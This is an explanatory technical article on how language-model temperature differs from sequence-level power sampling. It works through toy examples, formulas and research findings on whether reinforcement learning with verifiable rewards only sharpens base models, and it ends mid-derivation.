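# Token-level temperature and sequence-level power distributions in language model sharpening

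## How language models assign probability to text, and what "only sharpening" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text, and a program generates text by sampling from those probabilities. Sharpening a model means moving probability towards responses that were already likely. A user can do this during generation by concentrating either the distribution over each next word or the distribution over whole responses. Further training can also sharpen a model, and researchers disagree about how much of the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models is only sharpening. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) argues that if the gains came mainly from sharpening, better sampling could deliver much of the same improvement, and progress from this kind of training would level off at the quality of the pretrained model.

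### Tokens and whole responses

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but text in other languages breaks into smaller pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and a simplified model with four possible tokens gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end of the response.

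A whole response therefore has a probability as well, which is the product of its next-token probabilities. If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 once "all" is in place, the pair "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This product is the sequence probability, or likelihood, of the response.

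Such products shrink quickly. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) measured an average length of 600 tokens for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to a set of competition problems. If every token in a 600-token answer had a probability of 0.9, the whole answer would have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁸. Almost all long responses are so improbable that the model would practically never repeat them token for token. A response is therefore "likely" only in comparison with other responses.

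### Temperature

Temperature, written τ, is the usual control over how concentrated each next-token choice is. The network first produces a raw score for every token. The program divides the scores by τ before converting them to probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that the total is again one. Jurafsky and Martin give the results for the four-token example:

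| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the probability ratio between "all" and "that" is squared, from about 5.5 to about 30. At temperatures near zero, the program almost always picks the most probable token, a procedure called greedy decoding. Changing the temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking.

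A temperature between 0 and 1 has practical advantages. At a temperature of 1, the tiny probabilities of many odd tokens add up, and the program picks one of these tokens often enough to produce strange sentences. Greedy decoding, the limit as the temperature approaches 0, tends to produce generic and repetitive text.

### The power distribution

One can apply the same operation to whole responses. Take every possible response to a prompt, raise its sequence probability to a power α, and divide by the total:

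$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}.$$

This is the power distribution, which Karan and Du proposed as a target for reasoning tasks. With α = 1 it is the model's own distribution, and with α above 1 it is sharper. Sampling each token separately at a lower temperature does not produce this distribution. The sum in the denominator runs over all possible responses, which are far too many to enumerate, so in practice researchers sample from the power distribution only approximately. Methods for doing this are called power sampling.

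According to *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), a sharper distribution helps when a model gives the correct answer more probability than any single wrong answer but still usually produces a wrong one, because the wrong answers together have more probability. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.30 and seven wrong ones have 0.10 each. Ordinary sampling is right 30% of the time. Raising each probability to the power α = 4, the value Karan and Du used, gives the correct answer a weight of 0.0081 and each wrong one a weight of 0.0001, so sampling is right about 92% of the time.

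If instead the response with probability 0.30 is wrong and the correct one is among the seven with 0.10, the same exponent cuts the success rate from 10% to about 1%. A power above one increases the ratio between any two unequal probabilities without changing their order, so it helps only where more probable responses tend to be correct.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses "sharpening" more broadly, for any process that shifts a model towards responses with a high self-reward, meaning a score computed from the model itself. Log-probability is the simplest such score. The paper starts from the fact that computing the probability of a given response is easy, while finding the most probable response is computationally intractable (NP-hard) in the worst case. A model can therefore give high scores to good responses that ordinary sampling rarely produces.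 Huang and colleagues call this "hidden knowledge".

### Base models and the kinds of tuning

Pretraining adjusts a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the base model Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation names George W. Bush, then drifts into fragments of web text about gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. The tuned model Tülu 3 405B replies with two sentences giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

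Developers tune base models in several ways, often one after another. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on prompts paired with suitable responses. Those responses usually come from outside the model, so this stage can add something new. This is especially true when a stronger model wrote the responses, a practice called distillation.

Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one in each pair marked as better, usually by people. Training then makes responses like the better ones more probable. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert describes as largely changing style.

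Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose answers a program can check. The model generates responses, and the checker returns 1 for a correct final answer or for code that passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then raises the probability of the responses that scored 1. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to the same prompt. Some developers apply RLVR directly to a base model, and others apply it only after supervised fine-tuning. In the second case, the model after RLVR should be compared with the fine-tuned model to judge what the reinforcement learning changed.

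The suspicion that training only sharpens the model is strongest for RLVR, because this stage provides no worked solutions and the checker can reward only responses the model itself produced. RLVR could still do more than sharpen, because each update shifts the distribution, and after thousands of updates the model may sample responses that the starting model would almost never have produced.

### Measuring one attempt and many

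Most of the evidence consists of two scores. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single response. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k responses solves. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used pass@k to test Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. They display three programming problems on which a single response from Codex was correct with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Treat these three as a whole benchmark, and set beside Codex an invented tuned model that is more reliable on the first two problems and never solves the third:

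| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.005 | 36% | 80% |
| Invented tuned model | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0 | 53% | 67% |

The tuned model is well ahead with one attempt but behind with 100. In 100 attempts, Codex has about a 39% chance of solving even the third problem.

To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues drew n responses per problem (200 in their tests), counted the c correct ones, and averaged over problems the quantity

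$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that k responses picked at random from the n include a correct one. With one correct response among 200, the estimate for k = 100 is 0.5.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same crossing in real models. Across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with RLVR were ahead at k = 1, but their base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

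In mathematics, a model can reach the right final number by faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely as k, the number of attempts, grows. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, so luck does not explain much of the model's success there. They also point out that with an astronomical number of attempts, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a correct solution, so pass@k is informative only when k is small enough to be practical. For most comparisons, they limited k to between 128 and 1,024.

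### Three claims behind one phrase

"RLVR only sharpens the base model" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The weakest version, the accuracy claim, is that one could match the tuned model's pass@1 by sampling the base model differently, without further training.

A more exact version, the power claim, is that the tuned model's distribution over responses is the base model's distribution raised to some power α and renormalized. For a given prompt, the tuned model's log-probabilities must then equal α times the base model's, minus a constant, so both models must rank responses in the same order.

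The coverage claim is that any correct response the tuned model gives could also have come from the base model in a feasible number of samples. This version is closest to the argument of Yue and colleagues. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) uses a similar idea to define sharpening as training that raises pass@1 while leaving pass@k at larger k flat or lower.

The coverage claim can hold even when the power claim fails. In the earlier example, a wrong response has probability 0.30 and the correct one 0.10. If RLVR raises the correct response to 0.95, it reverses the base model's ranking, which no power above one can do. But coverage has not grown, because the base model would have produced the correct response in about ten attempts. Power sampling would have worsened performance on this problem, so this example would not support the accuracy claim either.

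The reverse is also possible. Suppose one correct response has probability one in a million, and just under a billion wrong responses each have probability one in a billion. With α = 4, the power distribution puts about 99.9% of its weight on the correct response. A model tuned to match this distribution exactly would satisfy the power claim and solve the problem nearly every time, while the base model would have about a one in a thousand chance of solving it in 1,024 attempts. Long responses have far smaller probabilities than these, so such a case is plausible.

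Two methods can reach the same average accuracy by solving different problems, so equal accuracy is little evidence that their distributions match. Higher accuracy also doesn't imply that a method solves more problems over several attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) tested power sampling on a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. On the MATH-500 benchmark, power sampling raised pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, but with eight attempts per problem it solved 400 problems, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling. On the harder AIME 2024 competition problems, it scored 9.6%, no better than ordinary sampling, while the model trained with RLVR scored 23.1%. The claim of equal accuracy therefore failed on AIME 2024, at least with this sampler and a limit of 8,192 tokens. The result doesn't show whether the base model could have solved the same problems as the RLVR model given many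 ordinary samples.

Findings on coverage vary with the setting. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning produced the sharpening pattern, but applying it directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. *KARL* (2026), which trained agents over many steps, reported that 37.2% of previously unsolved prompts became partly solved. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on chess puzzles and found that pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger ones, although on hard puzzles training produced correct moves that had been almost absent before.

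Whether a response counts as "almost absent" depends heavily on the number of attempts, k. A response with probability one in a thousand appears at least once in 16 attempts less than 2% of the time, and in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A gain that looks like new capability at k = 16 may look like sharpening at k = 1,024, so studies that stop at different values of k do not necessarily contradict each other.

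The dispute over power sampling began in October 2025, when Karan and Du reported that, without training or an answer checker, it gave untuned models nearly the same single-response accuracy as those models reach after GRPO. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) treats this as the same conclusion that Yue and colleagues had reached from pass@k, though Karan and Du's result is direct evidence only about single-response accuracy.

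## Why cooling each token does not sharpen whole responses

Setting the temperature to 1/α and sampling from the power distribution both raise the model's probabilities to the power α, but they normalize the results differently. Lowering the temperature rescales the probabilities to sum to one at every token, while the power distribution rescales them only once, over complete responses. The two methods can therefore give very different results, even for responses two tokens long. Karan and Du call it a common misconception that they are equivalent.

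### A model with four responses

In a simple example, a model's first token is *a* with probability 0.40 or *b* with probability 0.60. Only one token can follow *a*, while three equally likely tokens can follow *b*. The model therefore has four possible responses, one with probability 0.40 and three with probability 0.20 each.

| | Base model | Cooled, α = 2 | Power, α = 2 | Cooled, α = 4 | Power, α = 4 |
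|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The response starting with *a* | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.571 | 0.165 | 0.842 |
| Each response starting with *b* | 0.200 | 0.231 | 0.143 | 0.278 | 0.053 |
| All three starting with *b* | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.429 | 0.835 | 0.158 |

Cooling at α = 2, a temperature of 0.5, squares the two first-token probabilities to get 0.16 and 0.36, so the share of *a* is 0.16/0.52, or 0.308. Cooling doesn't change the second-token probabilities, because either one token has probability 1 or three tokens are equally likely. The power distribution instead squares the four response probabilities, giving 0.16 for the response starting with *a* and 0.04 for each of the others, so the share of *a* is 0.16/0.28, or 0.571.

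Cooling has made the most probable response less probable than it was in the base model. Once α passes about 2.7 (a temperature of about 0.37), this response becomes less probable than each of the other three.

People usually lower the temperature to make output more predictable, but in this example it makes the responses less predictable. The Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, rises from 1.33 nats in the base model to 1.38 after cooling at α = 2, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four responses. Under the power distribution, it falls to 1.15. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that entropy never falls as the temperature rises for a single choice from a fixed list. They warn that this may not hold for language models, which make a chain of choices.

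### One normalizer or one per token

The general case follows from writing out both distributions. With the prompt left out of the notation, let $y_{<t}$ stand for the tokens before position t. At that position, cooling divides by the total

$$Z_t(y_{<t}) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid y_{<t})^{\alpha},$$

where v runs over the vocabulary. Multiplying the steps together gives the cooled probability of a whole response:

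$$p_{\text{cool}}(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{\alpha}}{Z_t(y_{<t})} = \frac{p(y)^{\alpha}}{\prod_{t} Z_t(y_{<t})}.$$

The power distribution has the same numerator as the cooled distribution, but its denominator is a single number, the sum of $p(y')^{\alpha}$ over all responses. The cooled denominator depends on the response, because each $Z_t$ depends on the prefix. In the example with α = 2, the first token's normalizer is 0.52 for every response. The second token's normalizer is 1 after *a* and 1/3 after *b*, and dividing by 1/3 triples the weight of every response that starts with *b*.

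A normalizer is small when the model is uncertain. Rényi entropy, a family of measures of spread that includes Shannon entropy as the limit α → 1, makes this exact. For a distribution q,

$$H_\alpha(q) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log \sum_v q(v)^{\alpha}.$$

It is zero when one outcome is certain and log N when N outcomes are equally likely. From the definition, −log $Z_t$ equals (α − 1) times the Rényi entropy of the next-token distribution at step t. Substituting this into the cooled probability gives

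$$p_{\text{cool}}(y) \;\propto\; p_\alpha(y)\,\exp\Big[(\alpha-1)\sum_t H_\alpha\big(p(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Cooling thus gives the power distribution with extra weight on responses that pass through uncertain steps. In the example, the step after *b* has a Rényi entropy of log 3. At α = 2, the power distribution favours the response starting with *a* over each of the others by 4 to 1, but the extra factor of 3 changes these odds to 4 to 3. At α = 4, the factor is 27, and odds of 16 to 1 become 16 to 27.

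The entropies add up along a response, so the distortion can become very large in long texts. Suppose two 600-token responses have the same probability, but the next-token distributions along one have a Rényi entropy 0.01 nats higher on average. At α = 4, cooling each token makes that response about 66 million times as likely as the other, while the power distribution gives them equal probability.

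*Sharpen Without Search* uses the same identity to correct cooled samples. It weights each sample by the product of its normalizers, so that the weighted collection represents the power distribution. A response keeps most of its weight if the model was confident throughout, and loses most of it if many steps were uncertain. The paper also proves that, among proposals based only on the prefix, cooling gives the step-by-step weights the least variance, because the weight for a step is then the same whichever token the program draws. Cooling is therefore a sensible way to propose tokens for a power sampler, although it gives the wrong distribution on its own.

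### Matching tokens and matching responses

When α is a whole number, a simple procedure would sample exactly from each distribution. For the power distribution with α = 2, the procedure generates two responses independently and keeps one copy if they are identical. Otherwise it discards both and starts again. Both responses equal y with probability p(y)², so the kept responses follow the power distribution.

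To cool each token, a sampler draws two candidates for the next token and redraws both until they match. It then appends the matching token and moves on to the next position.

In the example, two complete responses are both the one starting with *a* 16% of the time, and they match on one of the three starting with *b* a total of 12% of the time. Two first tokens are both *b* 36% of the time. Two thirds of those pairs would differ at the second token, but they still count as matches when each token is cooled separately. Matching whole responses is impractical for long texts because two long responses are almost never identical.

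### The exact next-token rule

A program can also sample from the power distribution one token at a time if it uses the right next-token probabilities. To find the weight of a candidate token v, add up the powered probabilities of all the responses that begin with the current prefix followed by v. If s stands for everything after v, the sum factors as

$$\sum_s p(y_{<t}, v, s)^{\alpha} = p(y_{<t})^{\alpha}\; p(v \mid y_{<t})^{\alpha} \sum_s p(s \mid y_{<t}, v)^{\alpha}.$$

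The first factor is the same for every candidate and cancels. What remains is the rule that Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, state as a theorem:

$$p_\alpha(v \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{p(v \mid y_{<t})^{\alpha}\,\zeta_t(v)}{\sum_{u} p(u \mid y_{<t})^{\alpha}\,\zeta_t(u)}, \qquad \zeta_t(v) = \sum_s p(s \mid y_{<t}, v)^{\alpha}.$$

Without the lookahead factor ζ, the rule would be ordinary cooling. For a whole-number α, ζ is the probability that α independent continuations after v would all be identical. It equals 1 when only one continuation is possible and $N^{1-\alpha}$ when N continuations are equally likely. In the example with α = 2, ζ is 1 for *a* and 1/3 for *b*, so the weights are 0.16 and 0.36/3 = 0.12, which gives *a* its share of 0.571.

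Computing ζ exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation, and their number grows exponentially with the tokens still to come. Ji and colleagues rewrite it as an average over continuations drawn from the base model,

$$\zeta_t(v) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, v)}\big[p(s \mid y_{<t}, v)^{\alpha-1}\big],$$

so a program can estimate it by generating a few continuations for each candidate token, as some of the faster samplers do.

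Karan and Du describe the same difference as one between a sum of powers and a power of a sum. The power distribution gives *b* the weight 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.12, while cooling gives it (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20)² = 0.36. For α above 1, the power of the sum is larger unless a single completion has all of the token's probability. Cooling therefore overweights tokens that lead to many different responses.

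They also work out when the two methods rank a pair of tokens in opposite orders. Let one token have probability ε, all of it on a single completion, and let the other have a higher probability ε′, spread evenly over N completions. The power distribution gives the first token more weight, and cooling gives it less, whenever

$$\frac{\varepsilon'}{N^{1-1/\alpha}} < \varepsilon < \varepsilon'.$$

In the example, the left-hand side is 0.60/√3, or about 0.346, so the token with probability 0.40 satisfies the condition. The more completions the second token has, the lower the first token's probability can be while still satisfying it.

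Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* that, for any α above 1, the cooled and power distributions barely overlap for some two-token models. In one case of their construction, with α = 2, one opening token has probability 1/11 and a single completion, while the other has probability 10/11 and 10,000 equally likely completions. Cooling picks the token with the single completion about 1% of the time, while the power distribution picks it about 99% of the time.

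Real continuations are neither perfectly concentrated nor perfectly even. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give an exact comparison for any two candidate tokens a and b. Let $q_a$ and $q_b$ be the base model's distributions over everything that may follow each token. Then

$$\frac{\text{odds of } a \text{ against } b \text{ under the power distribution}}{\text{odds of } a \text{ against } b \text{ under cooling}} = \exp\big[(\alpha-1)\,(H_\alpha(q_b) - H_\alpha(q_a))\big].$$

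The result follows from the next-token rule, since a token's lookahead factor is exp[(1 − α)H_α], where H_α is the Rényi entropy of its continuations. In the example, this entropy is zero after *a* and log 3 after *b*. At α = 2, the odds of *a* to *b* are 4 to 9 under token-level cooling and 4 to 3 under the power distribution, so they differ by a factor of 3. At α = 4, they differ by a factor of 27.

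These entropies describe complete continuations, whereas the earlier identity added up the entropies of single next-token choices along one response. The entropies of complete continuations can easily differ by several nats. At α = 4, a difference of one nat changes the odds by a factor of about 20, and five nats by a factor of about three million. In general, an adjustment based only on the next-token probabilities cannot make this correction, because the same next-token probabilities can be followed by very different continuations.

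### Planning, guessing and paraphrase

Ji and colleagues use a toy problem to show why the lookahead factor might help reasoning. A model asked to work out 2 + 2 starts with a plan with probability 0.4 and with a guess with probability 0.6. The plan leads to a calculation and then to the correct answer 95% of the time, while the guess is correct 55% of the time. At α = 4, cooling reduces the share of plans to 16.5%, but the power distribution raises it to about 55%. Overall accuracy is 71% for the base model, 74% after cooling and 86% under the power distribution.

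The improvement depends on the planning branch being both more accurate and more concentrated. Suppose the model had ten equally likely wordings for the same calculation. Each correct planned response would then have a probability of 0.038 instead of 0.38. The power distribution would put only about 0.1% of its probability on planning, and its accuracy would fall to 69%, below that of the base model. Cooling would still reach 74%, because the choice of wording comes after the choice between planning and guessing.

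The lookahead factor measures how concentrated probability is over strings of tokens, so ten wordings of one argument count as ten responses. A careful derivation may have many more possible wordings than a short guess, so the mathematics alone does not show which method gives better answers.

### What a temperature schedule can reproduce

In the four-response example, no temperature can reproduce the power distribution, even if it changes from step to step. Temperature never changes the ranking of tokens, so *a* always stays less likely than *b* at the first step. The probability of *a* approaches 0.5 as the temperature goes to infinity, but the power distribution requires 0.571. Changing the temperature at the second step cannot help, because that step comes after the choice between *a* and *b*.

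Like low-temperature sampling, common methods of removing unlikely tokens do not, in general, find the most probable whole responses. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold, and ε-sampling keeps every token above a fixed probability. Both would remove *a* before *b*. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) classes these methods with low-temperature sampling as local decoding, because all of them change the next-token distribution one prefix at a time.

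When the power distribution does not reverse the order of any tokens, a schedule can sometimes match it. *Sharpen Without Search* gives an example in which the less probable first token, with probability 0.40, also has the more uncertain continuations. At α = 2, cooling lowers that token's probability to 0.308, while the power distribution lowers it to 0.213. An exponent of about 3.22 at the first token and 2 at the second would reproduce the power distribution exactly, but finding the 3.22 requires knowing the lookahead factors. With more than two candidate tokens, a single exponent usually could not match all their probability ratios.

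### When the two distributions agree

At α = 1, both methods leave the base model unchanged. For α above 1, they give the same distribution exactly when the product of the normalizers is the same for every possible response. This holds for a model that generates a fixed number of tokens and whose distribution at each position does not depend on earlier tokens. It also holds if the four-response example is changed so that *a*, like *b*, has three equally likely continuations. At α = 2, *a* then has probability 0.308 under both methods.

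The two rules also agree at the last token of a fixed-length response. No tokens follow it, so the lookahead factor is 1 for every candidate. In their proof, Karan and Du describe the next-token distributions as different at every step, but Ji and colleagues show that they match at the last one. The correction matters most where the choice of token strongly affects how concentrated the rest of the response will be.

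The two methods also have different limits as α grows. Cooling approaches greedy decoding. In the example, it chooses *b* and then splits its probability among three tied continuations, so each response it can produce has a probability of only 0.20 in the base model. The power distribution approaches putting all its probability on the response that has a probability of 0.40 in the base model. Tomihari and Sato prove that, in general, the power distribution's limit puts all the probability on the most probable response, or on the tied responses if there are several.

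This limit also explains why exact power sampling is hard. A fast exact sampler that worked for every model and every α would also find the most probable response, and finding that response is intractable in the worst case.

### Earlier work on sequence-level temperature

"Temperature" comes from statistical physics, where the Boltzmann distribution gives each state of a system a probability that depends on its energy. Token temperature uses the same formula, but *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) stresses that the formula is applied to one token given the preceding text, while the Boltzmann distribution covers states of the whole system. If a complete response is the state and its negative log-probability is the energy, the power distribution is a Boltzmann distribution at temperature 1/α.

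Cooling and the power distribution are the same operation on different lists of options. If every complete response were a single token, they would be identical. Mattei and Loureiro's results for a single choice therefore also apply to the power distribution over whole responses. Raising α never increases its entropy, and among all distributions over responses with the same entropy, the power distribution is the closest to the base model in KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

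*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) described token-level cooling as a "myopic" approximation to scaling the probabilities of whole sequences, more than two years before Karan and Du's paper. In its example, a model answers "tap cabinet", "tap door" or "close door" with probability 0.3 each, and gives irrelevant answers with the remaining 0.1. Two of the three actions start with "tap", so the first word is "tap" with probability 0.6 and "close" with probability 0.3.

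If the irrelevant answers count as one response with its own first token, cooling each token to a temperature of 0.5 lowers "close door" from 0.30 to about 0.20 and raises each "tap" action to about 0.39. Applying the same temperature to whole responses gives each of the three actions about 0.32. The imbalance arises only because the "tap" actions share a first word. If all three actions began with different words, cooling each token would also give them equal probabilities.

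Shih and colleagues fine-tuned models to generate from the sequence-level distribution directly. Their method weights each training text in proportion to its probability raised to the power α − 1. If the texts come from the model itself, this turns p into the required $p^{\alpha}$. They mostly used the original training data instead, because drawing fresh samples from the model made training about three times slower for language models.

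The weights of long texts vary enormously, so the method computed each token's weight using only the probability of the text from that token onward, up to a fixed horizon. It also capped the largest weights. These steps made training more stable, but the method no longer matched the power distribution exactly. After fine-tuning, generation required no more computation than ordinary sampling. On a multiple-choice analogy task, the method improved the accuracy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by 10% over token-level cooling.

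In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024), Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues studied the same distinction for top-p sampling and for top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. They built versions that normalize once over whole texts and approximated them with a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which proposes complete texts and accepts or rejects them using probability ratios. The global versions performed worse in most settings with Pythia language models. Gareev and colleagues concluded that the distortion from token-by-token normalization may be an important feature of ordinary decoding. They tested truncation, not powers, so the result does not carry over directly to power sampling, but it is evidence that normalizing over whole texts does not by itself improve them.

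## The theory of sharpening as self-improvement and as an account of reinforcement learning

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned models so that the extra computation for sharpening happens during training instead of with every later response. Huang and colleagues developed a general theory of this shift. They asked why training a model on its own output can improve it, even though processing that output cannot add information the model lacks. Their explanation is hidden knowledge, meaning that the model already contains good responses that are hard to find. A developer can search for these responses during training and train the model to produce them directly, so the search doesn't have to be repeated each time the model is used.

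### What counts as a sharpened model

The theory uses the log-probability of a whole response as the self-reward. For a prompt x, let y*(x) be the response with the highest probability under the base model. A trained model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the model must produce the base model's most probable response at least 80% of the time on at least 90% of prompts. The definition does not depend on whether y*(x) is correct or otherwise good, a question Huang and colleagues left to experiment.

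Greedy decoding returns a response whenever the model gives it more than half of the probability, because each of its tokens then has a conditional probability above one half. Training therefore does not have to push δ close to zero. If the response has half of the probability or less, greedy decoding can miss it, as it does in the earlier four-response example.

### Coverage and the cost of the search

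Huang and colleagues analysed algorithms that learn about the base model only by drawing responses and reading off their probabilities. The cost is the total number of responses drawn, and it depends on the coverage coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right].$$

The fraction inside the brackets is the average number of draws needed to get the most probable response. If that response has probability 0.01 on every prompt, the coefficient is 100. Because the coefficient averages over prompts, a few prompts where this probability is very small can dominate it. If the probability is 0.5 on 99% of prompts and one in a million on the rest, the coefficient is about 10,000.

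For some families of models, any such algorithm that draws the same number of responses to every prompt needs a total number of draws that grows nearly in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}/\varepsilon^2$. A simple fine-tuning method comes close to this limit. It draws N responses to each prompt, keeps the most probable one, and trains the model on the responses it kept. The method reaches the (ε, δ) standard with a number of draws of order

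$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where |Π| is the number of models that training could produce and ρ is the permitted chance of failure. For a fixed δ, this matches the lower limit up to logarithmic factors. A variant that adjusts the number of responses to each prompt can beat the limit, because its cost grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The proof assumes that the network can represent the distribution of best-of-N responses.

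The alternative resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, with log-probability as the reward. One version uses direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt. It has a similar guarantee, but only if the top response is at least 1 + γ times as probable as any other, where γ is the margin. The number of samples required grows as 1/γ². Two responses with nearly equal probabilities get nearly equal rewards, which makes them hard to separate through training. Best-of-N selection avoids this problem because it keeps the most probable response it samples, however small the lead.

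Reinforcement learning can also explore deliberately, which fine-tuning on base-model samples cannot. Huang and colleagues prove that, with an exploration bonus, the number of samples needed can depend on the complexity of the model family instead of on coverage. For a family whose log-probabilities are linear in d known features, up to normalization, this number is polynomial in d even when $C_{\text{cov}}$ is exponential in d. Nobody has shown that large language models have this structure.

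Coverage of the single most probable response is very hard to achieve for long texts. A 600-token response with a probability of 0.9 per token would take, on average, more than 10²⁷ draws to appear. Huang and colleagues therefore also prove versions of their results that need much less coverage because they accept responses whose log-probability is close to the maximum.

### Do the more probable samples score better?

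Huang and colleagues tested this weaker, more practical idea by drawing up to 50 responses per problem at temperature 1 and keeping the one with the highest log-probability. They used seven models, most of them already instruction-tuned, and six tasks covering mathematics, logic and science questions.

The selected response was more accurate on average than an ordinary sample for every pair of model and task. It also beat greedy decoding on at least one task for each model and with at least one model for each task, though not for every pair. Most of the gain came within the first 10 or 20 samples.

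Accuracy sometimes fell as N grew. For a weak model such as Llama 3.2 3B, probability was a poor indicator of correctness. With GPT-3.5 on school-level word problems, selection favoured short responses, which have higher probabilities but leave out the working. Dividing the log-probability by length, or taking a majority vote over final answers, usually gave larger gains. The models almost always produced at least one correct answer within 50 samples, so the remaining errors came largely from selecting the wrong response.

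Fine-tuning on the selected responses preserved some of the benefit. The fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini, sampled at temperature 1, beat greedy decoding from the original model by about 19% in relative terms on the MATH benchmark, 12% on a logic task and 2% on the word problems. Mistral 7B gained about 9% on MATH, but results varied widely between runs. These figures use the best checkpoint from each training run, so they are somewhat optimistic.

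### When reward training produces a power distribution

The same theory gives an exact test of the power claim for reinforcement learning. Suppose training maximizes the expected reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the base model p. For one prompt, the objective for a new model q is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

Now define the tilted distribution

$$p^*_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

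where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*_\beta).$$

The first term does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The tilted distribution is therefore the unique optimum.

If the reward is log p(y), the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ equals $p(y)^{1/\beta}$, and the optimum is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. Karan and Du's exponent of 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. For any other reward, the tilted distribution is a power of the base model exactly when

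$$r(x, y) = \beta(\alpha - 1)\log p(y \mid x) + b(x)$$

for every response the base model can produce. For each prompt, the reward must be a linear function of log-probability plus a constant. The constant b(x) can differ between prompts, but the slope must be the same everywhere if one exponent is to describe the whole model.

### Training on self-reward and on power samples

Tomihari and Sato use this result to turn power sampling into a training method. Maximizing the self-reward objective directly would require fresh samples from the model throughout training, so they instead draw responses from the base model with a power sampler, store them, and fine-tune the model on them. This changes the direction of the KL divergence that training minimizes, but the optimum is still the power distribution. They also prove that the trained model satisfies Huang and colleagues' definition of sharpening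 when α and the number of samples are large enough.

Whether the model also becomes more accurate depends on a covariance. If R(α) is the average true reward under the power distribution, then

$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha} = \mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim p_\alpha}\big(r_{\text{true}}(y), \log p(y)\big).$$

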